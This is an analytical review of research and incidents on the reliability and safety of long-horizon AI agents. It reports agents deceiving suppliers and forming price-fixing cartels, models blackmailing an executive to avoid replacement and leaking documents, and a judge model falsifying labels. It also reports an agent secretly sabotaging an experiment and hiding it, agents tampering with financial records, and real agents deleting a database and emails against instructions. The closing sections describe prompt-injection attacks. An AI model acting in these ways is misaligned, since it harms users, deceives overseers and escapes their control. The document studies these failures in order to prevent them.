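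The coherent agents also behave worse towards others. Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price. It planned to turn a rival into a dependent customer so it could dictate the rival's prices. In one run it called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" but later pursued it, reasoning that it could pass for "market stabilization". In Andon Labs' other business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to price-fixing, a gap that large would still occur by chance about one time in ten. In the September runs, Andon Labs found no collusion, but all three new models deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 invented price histories and misrepresented agreed terms, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 made a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

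Opus 5 fabricated supplier bids in a simulated business, but TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) points out that a simulation doesn't prove how an agent would act in a live one. Fable 5 often noted that its customers weren't real, and the score rewards only money. Disposition matters as well as ability, since Opus 4.8 behaved better than Fable 5. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Opus 4.8 turned down one collusion scheme as "risky and probably against the rules".

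Even so, better long-run coherence since 2025 has made agents less likely to fail by accident and more able to cheat on purpose, with much the same powers to act. The agents of 2025 also had email and a bank account, but the worst they did was ruin themselves and send absurd threats. A false price history or a policy of concealment is useful only to an agent that can keep its account consistent over many weeks.

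### What the labels separate

Vending-Bench tests only one job, but in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) looked for causes of failure across four kinds of work: websites, a computer's command line, databases, and a pair of simulated robot arms. Their test, HORIZON, starts with short tasks that agents can do and lengthens them in stages. In some cases they inserted steps that no agent could skip, and in others they joined several separate tasks into one. Together, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded in 36.3% of 3,132 runs.

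A language model then read the 1,995 failed runs and labelled each with one of seven causes. Three concern what the agent keeps or assumes: memory limitation (the information has dropped out of the context), catastrophic forgetting (the information is still there but the agent ignores it) and false assumption. The other four are planning errors, misread instructions, trouble with the environment and the build-up of earlier mistakes.

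Wang, Bai and colleagues conclude that planning errors and forgetting come to dominate failures as tasks get longer. This may be true, but their published figures break down the causes by type of work and by model, not by task length, so a reader can't check the claim or tell how fast each cause's share of failures changes.

Planning errors were by far the most common cause of failure. They made up 94.9% of failures with the robot arms, 79.3% with databases and 74.9% on websites. Only command-line work had a real mixture, with 36.7% planning errors, 25.9% misread instructions, 17.3% environment trouble and 15.1% memory limitation. Catastrophic forgetting was rare. For GPT-5-mini, the three causes related to memory and belief add up to 20.8% of failures, and memory limitation alone accounts for 18.3%, which leaves at most 2.5% for catastrophic forgetting. The same subtraction for Claude leaves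 at most 4.4%.

The two models also failed differently. Memory limitation caused 18.3% of GPT-5-mini's failures and 2.2% of Claude's, while Claude had more trouble with its environment (32.5%) and with instructions (16.5%). Their overall success rates were close, at 33.4% for GPT-5-mini and 39.9% for Claude. Claude still failed most of the time even though it rarely ran out of memory, which suggests that other limits would soon bind if the memory limit were removed. Part of the difference between the models may come from the mix of tasks, since only GPT-5-mini's failures include database and robot-arm tasks.

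How far should anyone trust the labels? Two experts independently labelled 40 failed runs, and their agreement came to a kappa of 0.61. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e the rate expected by chance. If two people labelling at random would agree 30% of the time, a kappa of 0.61 means they actually agreed on about 73% of the runs. The language model's labels matched one expert's with a kappa of 0.84. It would be odd for a model to agree with an expert better than another expert does, unless the researchers had tuned it to that expert's judgments, and calibration was indeed a step in their procedure. The 0.84 therefore shows that the model can reproduce one person's reading of these runs. It doesn't show that the reading is right.

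The reporting also contains errors. In one chart, the three memory-and-belief causes account for 27.5% of failures, but the figures for the two models work out to about 15%. The caption of another chart names two older models, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, next to the same success rates. The big differences, such as the one between planning and forgetting, would probably survive a correction, but small ones might not.

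A deeper problem is that the same behaviour can fit several labels. In one of Wang, Bai and colleagues' examples, an agent has to report the total of a cancelled order. It reads the figure, $365.42, then wanders into the shop's video games section and eventually runs out of steps. This failure is labelled accumulated error. In another example, an agent reads the same figure, goes to the same section and then returns to look for the total again. This failure is attributed to the agent losing the figure from its working memory. Both agents had the answer and didn't report it, and an observer has to guess why.

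Wider surveys have the same problem. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) merges more than sixty named types of error from 27 papers into six groups, and puts planning failures and decline over long tasks in separate groups. But it reports that agents fail at planning on TravelPlanner, a test in which they draw up trips under many constraints, partly because they lose track of which constraints the plan already meets, and that sounds like forgetting. It also reports that web agents' success rates dropped from 40–50% to below 10% when a long history came before the task. The needed information was still in the context window, but the agents lost track of their goal and got stuck in loops. Albayaydh and colleagues admit that another team might draw the boundaries between groups differently.

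Intervening in a failed run is a better way to tell the causes apart. Researchers can go back to just before the bad decision, put the missing fact at the end of the context, and let the agent continue. If it now succeeds, memory was the problem, but if it makes the same mistake, the failure had another cause. HORIZON's labels can't settle this because they come from reading records of finished runs, but a smaller study of planning included an intervention.

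### One step at a time

Suppose an agent has to follow links in a database of facts to find out where a film director's wife went to university. From the film's entry, it can follow one link to the director and another to a university where the crew shot some scenes. The university link looks more relevant to the question, but it doesn't lead to the answer.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, argue that step-by-step reasoning falls into exactly this kind of trap. An agent that reasons this way gives each available action a score for how promising it looks now, and takes the best. An agent that looks ahead also asks what each action would make possible:

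$$a_{\text{step}}=\arg\max_a \hat r(s,a), \qquad a_{\text{ahead}}=\arg\max_a \big[\hat r(s,a)+V_k(s')\big].$$

Here r̂(s, a) is the immediate score of action a in situation s, s′ is the situation that follows, and V_k(s′) is the best total score the agent can find within k further steps. Suppose the dead end scores 0.9, while the link to the director scores 0.2 and leads to two more links worth 1 each. The step-by-step agent takes the dead end and finishes with 0.9, while the agent that looks ahead takes the link to the director and finishes with 2.2.

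Beam search, which keeps several candidate routes open, can still discard the right one at the first step because it ranks unfinished routes by their scores so far. Wang, Wu and colleagues prove that, however many routes are kept, this happens in some environment, and that the loss can be arbitrarily large. They also prove that in some environments looking one step ahead is enough to find the best route where every step-by-step method fails. These are worst-case results, so they show that such environments can exist but not how common they are.

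The experiments used real question sets and a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. The agent answered each question by following links through a set of facts guaranteed to contain a correct route. The environment was fully known, and nothing in it changed or happened by chance. Even so, the step-by-step agent usually left the correct route within the first few decisions and rarely got back to it. Accuracy fell steeply as questions needed more links. Beam search delayed the fall a little, and looking ahead slowed it considerably.

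When Wang, Wu and colleagues forced the correct first step, all the strategies did equally well, but when they forced a trap instead, all of them failed. Much of the difference between the strategies therefore came from the first step.

Early errors are hard to undo because the step-by-step agent compares only the options in front of it and never weighs its current route against the one it gave up. After the wrong turn, every available link belongs to the wrong part of the database, but one of them always looks best. The agent that looks ahead can see that all the continuations are poor, and it recovered from ordinary mistakes much more often, though not from the forced traps.

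This is the best evidence so far that agents can fail for lack of reasoning depth even when the necessary information is available. Wang, Wu and colleagues also built a planner, FLARE, which simulates possible futures, commits to one action and then plans again. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model using FLARE often beat GPT-4o using step-by-step reasoning.

The result isn't decisive, for two reasons. All strategies could reach the same information, but looking ahead in a database of facts means reading more of it, so an agent that looks ahead has more information when it decides. The study also equates reasoning with choosing one step at a time. Current models often consider several plans in their private reasoning and drop the bad ones before acting, so a result for a small 2024 model may be weak evidence about them.

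### A hundred steps

The cost of unrecovered errors is easy to calculate. Suppose a job has n steps, each with a probability ε of an error that ruins the result. If the agent notices and repairs a share r of its errors before they do damage, its chance of finishing correctly is

$$P=\big(1-\varepsilon(1-r)\big)^n.$$

With 100 steps and a 1% error rate, as for the 100-item list in the previous section, the results are:

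| Share of errors repaired | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| 50% | 61% |
| 80% | 82% |
| 90% | 90% |

Repairing half the errors helps exactly as much as making half as many. A model can therefore become far more reliable on long tasks by checking its work, even if it is no more accurate at each step.

Errors stop compounding when the agent checks its belief against the world before acting on it again. For the vending agent, this means looking in the storeroom before writing to the FBI. Checking works only if the error leaves a visible trace, the agent looks for it, and the damage is reversible. In one of HORIZON's examples, a database agent deletes the backup before it has finished moving the data. If the move then fails, the agent can find the mistake by checking but can't undo it.

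The formula also assumes that one error doesn't make the next more likely, but in practice it often does. The vending agents made hundreds of bad decisions after a single wrong belief. Results from HORIZON's robot-arm tasks suggest something similar. GPT-5-mini succeeded on 92.6% of the shortest tasks, and its success rate fell to 40.7%, 25.9% and 7.4% as the tasks grew longer. If errors were independent, a task would have to be about twelve times as long as the shortest ones for the success rate to fall to 40.7%. The second-shortest tasks presumably weren't that long, so the longer tasks must have been harder in some way besides having more steps.

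These tasks are also the clearest case in HORIZON of a limit on reasoning. The prompt gave the agent the positions of three coloured cubes and four possible actions, so there was almost nothing to remember. But the agent had to write its whole plan before the simulator carried out any of it. In one failed run, the plan had a gripper pick up a cube and then grasp a second one while still holding the first. An agent that could watch the arms might have noticed the problem after one move. Because the test combined a weakness in planning with a complete lack of feedback, we can't tell from it how much feedback would have helped.

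### What a bigger budget buys

If checking and repairing matter this much, agents should do better on long tasks when they are allowed more steps. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured this in 2026. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports results as time horizons, which express an agent's ability in human working time. Testers find out how long skilled people need for each of many tasks. They then fit a curve to the agent's success rate, which falls as tasks get longer, and find the task length at which the curve crosses a chosen success rate. An 80% time horizon of two hours means the agent has an 80% chance of succeeding at a task that takes a skilled person two hours.

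METR, a research group that tests AI systems, popularised the measure using a 50% success level, which gives longer horizons for the same agent than an 80% level does. If fatal errors occurred at a constant rate, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon. Albayaydh and colleagues cite METR's 2025 finding that the 50% horizon on software and research tasks had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that time, the best models succeeded at less than 10% of tasks that took people over four hours.

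AISI measured 80% horizons on narrow hacking tasks and varied the token budget, the total number of tokens an agent could use per task. Increasing the budget twentyfold, from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, made horizons six or seven times as long. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours, and the best models' rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. About 8% of the tasks were solved only in runs with a budget of at least 10 million tokens. No model with a budget under 30 million tokens completed a simulated network attack that AISI estimates would take an expert 20 hours.

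The model's weights didn't change between these runs, so ability alone can't have been the limit at 2.5 million tokens. It is less clear what the extra tokens provided, since the model uses tokens for both reading and thinking. An agent with 50 million tokens can try more attacks and learn something about the target from every failed attempt, so its breadth and depth grow together.

Rereading also makes token counts harder to interpret. A Vending-Bench run used about 25 million tokens over at most 2,000 messages, an average of at least 12,500 tokens per message. An order or a stock check takes a few hundred, so most of the total must have come from the model processing the same history repeatedly. An agent can therefore use a large token budget without learning or working out much that is new.

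Separating the two explanations would require one budget for text from the environment and another for the model's own thinking, but AISI used a single budget. Part of the gain may also have a simpler cause, since a run that hits the cap counts as a failure even if the agent had made no mistake. A fixed cap cuts off the longest tasks first, because the tokens needed rise steeply with the length of the task. AISI found that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour's work millions, and a week's work billions.

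Newer models gained more from a bigger token budget than older ones. Over the past year, the best models' horizons grew about 60% faster when AISI measured them at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. This makes it harder to limit an agent by limiting its tokens, because each new model gets more out of a given increase, and tokens keep getting cheaper. It is also a reason to distrust older estimates of what agents can do, since most testers used small budgets.

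But more computation doesn't always help. AISI found that on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. Albayaydh and colleagues describe a study of ten agents in which neither longer reasoning nor more attempts reliably raised success. The study's explanation was partly a "context ceiling", beyond which more reasoning doesn't help because the working memory is full, and partly a "verification gap", meaning that the agents couldn't tell which of their attempts had worked.

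The verification gap would reconcile these findings. AISI saw the largest gains in code, hacking and mathematics, where an agent can immediately check its work, for example by running a program or testing an attack. Such feedback raises r in the formula above. When an agent gets no clear sign that it has gone wrong, extra steps give it more chances to make mistakes but few chances to correct them.

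This difference between kinds of work also affects how dangerous an agent can be. A hijacked agent trying to break into a server can tell clearly whether each attempt worked, so it can keep recovering from its mistakes until its budget runs out. An agent trying to manipulate an organisation over several months would get slower and more ambiguous feedback, so a bigger budget would probably help it less.

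## Do agents do harm because they see too much or too little?

Agents do harm both when they see too much and when they see too little. In experiments set in fictional companies, they blackmailed people or leaked documents after reading messages that gave them a motive and a means. In two widely reported accidents, agents destroyed real data after losing or ignoring an instruction. The harm depends much more on which facts are in an agent's context when it acts, and what it tends to do with them, than on how much it reads.

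### An agent reads about its replacement

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025) put models in the role of Alex, an agent that oversees email at a fictional company. Alex could read all the company's email and send messages without human approval. In the main experiment, its instructions also gave it the goal of serving American interests. Alex then learned from the emails that the company was moving away from that goal, that an executive named Kyle planned to replace it later that day, and that Kyle was having an affair.

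Nobody told Alex to threaten anyone, but the scenario implied that blackmail was the only way to stop the replacement, since colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind and the rest of the board was out of reach. In a second scenario, a company that claimed to share Alex's goal asked it for confidential defence blueprints. The emails in that scenario guaranteed that Alex would not be replaced, so only the conflict over goals could motivate a leak.

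Anthropic ran each scenario 100 times with each of 16 models. The table shows how often nine of them did harm and the average rate for all 16.

| Model | Blackmail: threat and goal conflict | Blackmail: threat only | Leak: goal conflict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
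| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% | 6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9% | 0% | 76% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% | 44% |
| Average of all 16 | 62% | 33% | 60% |

Removing the goal conflict roughly halved the average blackmail rate. When Anthropic also removed the threat, no model blackmailed anyone. In the matching version of the espionage scenario, only one run of Llama 4 Maverick leaked documents. The models in this control experiment still had sensitive personal information but did no harm with it because they had no reason to.

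A few changes to the text that Claude Opus 4 read raised its blackmail rate from 0% to 96%, while its permissions stayed the same. This is strong evidence that what an agent reads can determine whether it does harm. It is weaker evidence about the effect of context breadth, because Anthropic changed what the messages said, not how many the agent could read. The prompt also already contained the messages, so the agent didn't have to find them. In an earlier demonstration, Claude Sonnet 3.6 did find them by operating an email program on a screen, but that method was too slow for hundreds of runs.

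Seeing more would still raise the risk, because the agent would be more likely to come across a compromising message. If one message in 10,000 could be used as leverage, an agent that reads 100 messages has a 1% chance of seeing at least one, and an agent that reads 10,000 has a 63% chance.

Ability is a poor explanation for the differences between models. Claude Sonnet 3.6 blackmailed Kyle in 87% of runs, and its successor, Sonnet 3.7, did so in 65%. Qwen3-235B hardly ever used blackmail but leaked the blueprints in three-quarters of runs. Disposition seems to matter more, and it is hard to correct with an instruction. When Anthropic explicitly told Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage or disclose confidential information, blackmail fell from 96% to 37% and leaking from 96% to 75%.

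### How artificial is the dilemma?

Anthropic concedes that real agents usually have options other than harm or failure. It also warns of a "Chekhov's gun" effect, in which placing the important facts next to each other in the prompts may have led models to assume they should use them. A real mailbox would bury the same two facts among thousands of routine messages, and an agent might never connect them.

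Anthropic's researchers also searched for prompts that would produce this behaviour. On the forum page *Was Anthropics case study where agents used blackmail to avoid shutdown debunked?*, a quote from the lead researcher, Aengus Lynch, describes going through hundreds of prompts before Claude resorted to blackmail. Lynch was surprised that the same prompts then worked on other companies' models. The behaviour is therefore probably not specific to Claude, but this doesn't show that the situations that produce it are common.

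*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader criticism. It compares research on scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues goals of its own, with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language, which relied on anecdotes, attributed human traits too readily and lacked a strong theory. Anthropic's blackmail experiment wasn't anecdotal, since it tested 16 models and included a control. The criticism of weak theory is more applicable, because Anthropic couldn't say why models blackmailed Kyle even when their replacement had the same goals. It suspected a mixture of self-preservation, bad reasoning and doubt that the situation was as described.

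*Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations* defends such tests but asks for a way to measure how strongly a prompt pushes a model to act on its own initiative. Researchers could then compare invented prompts with the ones businesses write. Without such a measure, they can't use the 96% figure to estimate how often blackmail would happen in a real office.

The figure also varies widely between similar tests. In *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter–Möbius Loops?*, Hryszko (2026) ran a simplified version in which the agent answers once instead of working through several steps. Over 200 trials each, Gemini 2.5 Pro turned to coercion in 41.5%, Grok 4 in 5.5%, Claude Opus 4 in 2.0% and GPT-4o in none. The original study reported 96% for a model also named Claude Opus 4. Hryszko suggests that developers may have added safeguards since then, and that the simpler setup may have put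 less pressure on the models.

Hryszko also varied information and reasoning. Adding a few sentences describing 18 months of trusting collaboration cut Gemini's rate from 41.5% to 19.0%. In a separate run without those sentences, giving Gemini a scratchpad to reason in made almost no difference (42.0% with it, 42.4% without). When the sentences were included, the rate was 20% with a scratchpad and 35% without. So extra reasoning lowered the rate only when Gemini also had reassuring information, although Gemini may have reasoned privately in every condition.

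*Narration-of-Thought* (2026) repeated the original blackmail and espionage scenarios and found that, by mid-2026, models mostly refused to do harm. It calls for harder, less public scenarios, since developers and models may both have learned from the published ones.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic reduced the problem. The paper attributes it mainly to safety training that consisted almost entirely of chat without tools. Anthropic first trained a model on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in similar dilemmas, which lowered its rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the assistant also explained its values lowered the rate to about 3%. A far smaller set, in which the assistant advised users who faced dilemmas of their own, worked just as well.

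These results show that a developer can remove much of this harm without limiting what the agent sees or making it less intelligent. They also show that a good test score can be misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenarios resembling the test, almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

Giving an agent another option can also reduce harm. Hryszko cites a 2025 study by Gomez in which agents could report their concerns through a channel outside the company's control. Across ten models, this lowered the blackmail rate from 38.7% to 1.2%.

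### What newer agents do with what they read

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) looks for new kinds of failure in models such as Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. One experiment isolates the effect of a single fact. A model acting as a judge reads a record in which another AI refuses its operator's instruction on ethical grounds, for example because following it would assist mass surveillance. The judge has to label the other AI "compliant" or "non-compliant", and the correct label is always "non-compliant".

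Three versions of the prompt differed in one sentence. In the first, the sentence said that developers would use "non-compliant" records to train future models not to refuse like this. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of 90 calls with this version and in 27.8% without the sentence. When the sentence said that "compliant" records would serve as the bad examples, the rate was 16.7%. Claude Opus 4.8 went from 74.4% in the first version to 3.3% in the reversed one. The judge had the same record and the same two labels each time, and learning how its answer would be used led it to falsify the answer.

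More information could also improve the judge's behaviour. When the prompt stated explicitly that even an ethical refusal counts as "non-compliant", Mythos Preview's rate of wrong labels in the first version fell from 85.6% to 6.7%. But 75.6% of its calls then produced no valid label, mostly because it refused to give one. An owner who wants honest labels would do better to withhold one fact and add this clarification, and neither change has much to do with the total amount the judge reads.

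Models from other companies falsified far fewer labels (11.1% for GPT-5.5 and 1.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro). They weren't necessarily more honest, because Lynch and colleagues chose refusals of a kind that Claude models tend to approve of.

Gemini 3.1 Pro did worst in a different scenario. As a research agent at a fictional AI lab, it read workplace messages showing that its objections to an experiment had failed and that the project leader had restricted its right to post. It interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and concealed this in 11 of them. In one run it replaced a data file with zeros, so that the training appeared to succeed but had no effect. Of the 11 other models, only one interfered covertly, in a single run. All the models could read the same messages, which suggests that the gap came from differences in disposition, but the researchers had developed the scenario partly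 by testing it on Gemini.

In a third scenario, agents see too little at first and then misuse what they see. A founder who is closing a startup has paid himself $35,000 and wants to hide the payment from investors. In one run, GPT-5.5 sent a misleading notice to 11 investors before it opened a folder it had access to, in which a lawyer had asked the founder to wait for approval. After reading the lawyer's note and a record of the payment, GPT-5.5 deleted the payment from the company's files at the founder's request.

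GPT-5.5 tampered with records in 13 of 20 runs, DeepSeek V4 in all 20 and Claude Opus 4.8 in one. In some other runs, GPT-5.5 recognised the fraud and refused to help, and in at least one it acted without permission, leaking the founder's private files to the lawyer and warning the investors. The same model thus responded to the evidence on the laptop by concealing the fraud in some runs and by refusing to help or acting against its user in others.

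Restricting what these agents could do also had a weakness, because an agent that can talk to people may be able to act through them. In a scenario about a misreported safety test, Claude Opus 4.5 couldn't email anyone outside the company. Instead, it gave a hesitant employee the evidence and drafted a message for her to post.

### Refusals in long contexts

Text irrelevant to a decision can also change an agent's behaviour. Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, gave four models harmless tasks and harmful ones, such as fraud and disinformation. They padded the tasks with up to 200,000 tokens of filler, either random tokens, fiction, encyclopedia articles or descriptions of other tasks.

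With random filler after the task, the refusal rate of GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, rose from about 5% to about 40%. Its score on harmless tasks fell from about 80% to 40%. An agent does harm only if it both agrees to the task and manages to carry it out, so roughly

$$\text{harm} \approx (1-\text{refusal rate}) \times \text{competence}.$$

This gives 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76 without filler and 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24 with it, about the same threefold drop that Hadeliya and colleagues measured in the model's performance on harmful tasks. The match is approximate because the score on harmless tasks may already include some mistaken refusals.

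Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate moved in the opposite direction, falling from about 80% to 10% according to the study's abstract, but by half according to the results section. At 200,000 tokens, the model also scored zero on harmless tasks, and an agent that can't complete any task poses little threat even if it agrees to commit fraud.

DeepSeek-V3.1 is more worrying. With up to 50,000 tokens of filler, it refused slightly less often and scored higher on harmful tasks, while its score on harmless ones fell by only about 10 points over the whole range. The fourth model, GPT-5, refused at a consistently high rate. An agent that stays competent in a long context but stops refusing is dangerous. Newer models recall long contexts much better, so their competence no longer collapses so early, but these results don't show whether their refusals hold up equally well.

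The study tested only four models, enough to show that refusal rates sometimes shift but not whether they usually rise or fall. Hadeliya and colleagues used the easiest version of each task, with step-by-step instructions, and accessed the models through providers that may apply their own safety filters. Random tokens are also very different from the contents of a real mailbox. Some of the extra refusals may not have come from safety training.

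### Drift that passes from one agent to the next

An agent's own history affects its behaviour more than filler text does. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) measured goal drift, or movement away from the assigned goal, in agents managing a simulated hedge fund. The agents had instructions to maximise profit, while news and messages from stakeholders pushed them to favour low emissions. The paper scored drift from 0, when all the money is in stocks that serve the goal, to 1, when all of it is in stocks that work against the goal.

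Over 30 steps of this pressure, the older GPT-4o-mini drifted and the newer models hardly did at all. Menon and colleagues then gave the newer models a fund that GPT-4o-mini had already steered away from its assigned goal, along with the original instruction and the record of those 30 steps. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash kept buying the wrong stocks. Models that reason before acting resisted better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to the goal.

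In a harder version, the agent was told to minimise emissions for 32 steps and then switch to profit. When the newer models took control ten steps after the switch, most recognised the current goal and invested new money accordingly. But they kept the old holdings, and only GPT-5.1 consistently reduced drift to zero within ten steps.

These agents had the right instruction in their context but didn't follow it, so the extra material must have caused the failure. Reasoning helped inconsistently. When the researchers reversed a fund's goal halfway through, Claude Sonnet 4.5 adopted the new goal with its thinking mode on and stuck to the old one with it off. In a shorter version of the takeover test, however, thinking helped Gemini 2.5 Flash but not Sonnet 4.5.

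A missing detail could also cause drift. GPT-5-mini recovered fully only when the prompt stated that the budget included stocks the fund already held. Each condition had only ten runs, and in all the main tests where a model took over from another agent, the history it inherited came from the same weak model. A similar simulation of a hospital emergency room also suggested that the effect depends heavily on the setting. Still, if an owner switches to a better model halfway through a job and the new model inherits the old agent's history, the switch may offer less protection than the new model's test scores suggest.

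### A database, an inbox and a rejected contribution

Information that the agent lacked or disregarded plays a larger part in the real accidents. The database deletion described earlier happened in July 2025, when the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent from the software company Replit. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It did this during a "code and action freeze" meant to prevent any changes. SFist (2025) reports that the agent also had a standing instruction to show all proposed changes before making them.

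The agent later told Lemkin that it had reacted to empty search results and, in words quoted by Tom's Hardware, "panicked instead of thinking". This is poor evidence about the cause, because a model asked to explain a mistake will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is true. The agent was wrong when it said the data couldn't be restored. LatestLY reproduces a post in which Lemkin reports that the restoration worked.

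Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. He announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones and was working on a mode in which the agent could only plan. The freeze evidently hadn't removed the agent's permission to delete.

The second accident, in February 2026, involved OpenClaw, software that gives an AI agent broad access to its user's accounts and tools. Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, had asked the agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to do nothing until she told it to. TechBriefly (2026) reports that this worked for weeks on a small test inbox. When Yue connected the agent to her main inbox, it deleted more than 200 emails. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it.

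Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes Yue's explanation that the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the summary lost her original instruction. Yue had also deleted every line she could find in the agent's settings that told it to be proactive, but thought she might have missed one. Her explanation fits how compaction works, but it rests on her own account. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records only that the agent reportedly tried to delete emails.

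Lynch and colleagues describe a third case, also from 2026, in which an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a change to matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into reversing the decision. This wasn't an accident in the same sense as the first two cases, because the agent met an obstacle and turned to coercion, as in the blackmail experiment but in a milder form. Anthropic had written in 2025 that it knew of no such behaviour in real deployments.

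### What would have prevented these incidents?

For each incident, we can judge whether the harm would have been prevented by restricting what the agent could read, restricting what it could do, or giving it a better reasoning model. We can't be certain, because nobody has rerun the incidents with those changes.

| Incident | Less reading access? | Less permission to act? | Better reasoning? |
|---|---|---|---|
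| Replit database | No, if it could still delete | Yes, without the right to change live data | Probably, since empty results are no reason to delete |
| OpenClaw inbox | Perhaps, since a smaller inbox might not have triggered compaction | Yes, if software had required approval for each deletion | Perhaps, if the agent had asked before a mass deletion |
| Matplotlib attack | Partly, though the agent may have needed only public information | Yes, if a person had approved what it published | Unclear, since a better reasoner might write a more damaging attack |

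The second column was almost certain to contain clear answers, and it has three. An incident gets onto such a list because an agent did something, so removing its permission to do it would always have helped. The important question is how much usefulness the agent would lose. An assistant that can't delete email is still useful for sorting it, but a coding agent that can't change anything is much less useful. Replit's remedy also shows that the first two columns can overlap, because moving an agent to a development database can stop it from both seeing and changing the live data.

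The reading column is more informative. A narrower view would not reliably have prevented any of the three incidents. It would have helped most with the inbox, and only by keeping the agent's context short enough to retain Yue's instruction. Adding information would have worked better. If the software had repeated the instruction after every compaction, the agent would at least have known that it needed her approval. The Replit agent is harder to judge because it is unclear from reports whether its instructions were still in its context when it deleted the database.

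Three incidents are enough to show that an agent can do real damage without a wide view or great intelligence, but too few to show how often each remedy would work. None of them would clearly have been prevented by limits on what the agent could read. Even if they were a random sample, that result would be consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with such limits preventing up to 63% of all incidents.

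The three cases are also far from a random sample. Two became known because the victims posted about them, and in all three the damage was visible at once. Victims may not notice a theft of private data. The list contains no hijacked agent, although the first section described one that read a planted instruction and published its user's private repositories, which it could not have done without access to them. A list of unnoticed data thefts would probably have a "yes" in the reading column of almost every row.

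## How can an agent's view be narrowed, and at what cost?

An owner can narrow an agent's view by hiding tools, checking each call, shortening the results the agent reads, or keeping outside text away from the model that makes the decisions. In the better tests, these designs cut successful hijackings from about half of attempts to about one in twenty, and the agents still completed nearly as many tasks. Most of that protection seems to have come from limiting what the agents could do. It is harder to measure how much limiting only what they read helps, because the usual tests count harmful actions.

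### Least privilege, and why agents rarely get it

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the rule of least privilege in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). A program should have only the access its job requires, so that it does less damage if it fails or someone takes it over. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) applies this rule and two others from the 1975 paper to AI agents. Complete mediation means the system checks every access, not just the first. Psychological acceptability means the protection doesn't annoy people so much that they switch it off.

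Organisations were breaking the rule of granting only necessary access long before they had agents. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor's finding that accounts across several cloud services used only 1% of their permissions, and a study in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more access than they needed. Companies grant human staff access by job role because setting new permissions for every task would take too much of people's time, according to *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026).

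Developers are especially tempted to give agents broad access. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) explain in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that developers connect many tools and credentials at the start because an agent's value lies in handling varied requests. A missing permission also causes a failure that the user notices at once, while an unnecessary one causes no trouble until something goes wrong. Agents don't reliably limit themselves to the access they need. In a study of 544 scenarios that Parkinson and colleagues cite, 6 of 11 agents picked an overpowered tool in more than 30% of cases where a weaker one would have been enough.

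### Why reading hostile text is a risk

A language model receives its owner's instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text, and it can't reliably tell them apart. Prompt injection exploits this. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) gives the example of a stranger who emails an assistant and tells it to forward all of its user's mail to a third party. The stranger doesn't need to log in to the user's account, because the assistant already has access.

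Parkinson and colleagues build their own design around a combination that Willison named the "lethal trifecta": private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. Untrusted content can carry the attacker's instruction, private data gives the attacker something to steal, and the outside channel delivers it. The expected loss from theft is then roughly

$$p_{\text{read}} \times p_{\text{obey}} \times p_{\text{send}} \times v,$$

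where the first three factors are the chances that the agent reads a planted instruction, follows it and is able to send data out, and v is the value of the private data it can reach. If any factor is zero, so is the loss. Two parts of the trifecta, private data and untrusted content, concern what the agent reads, and only the outside channel concerns what it does.

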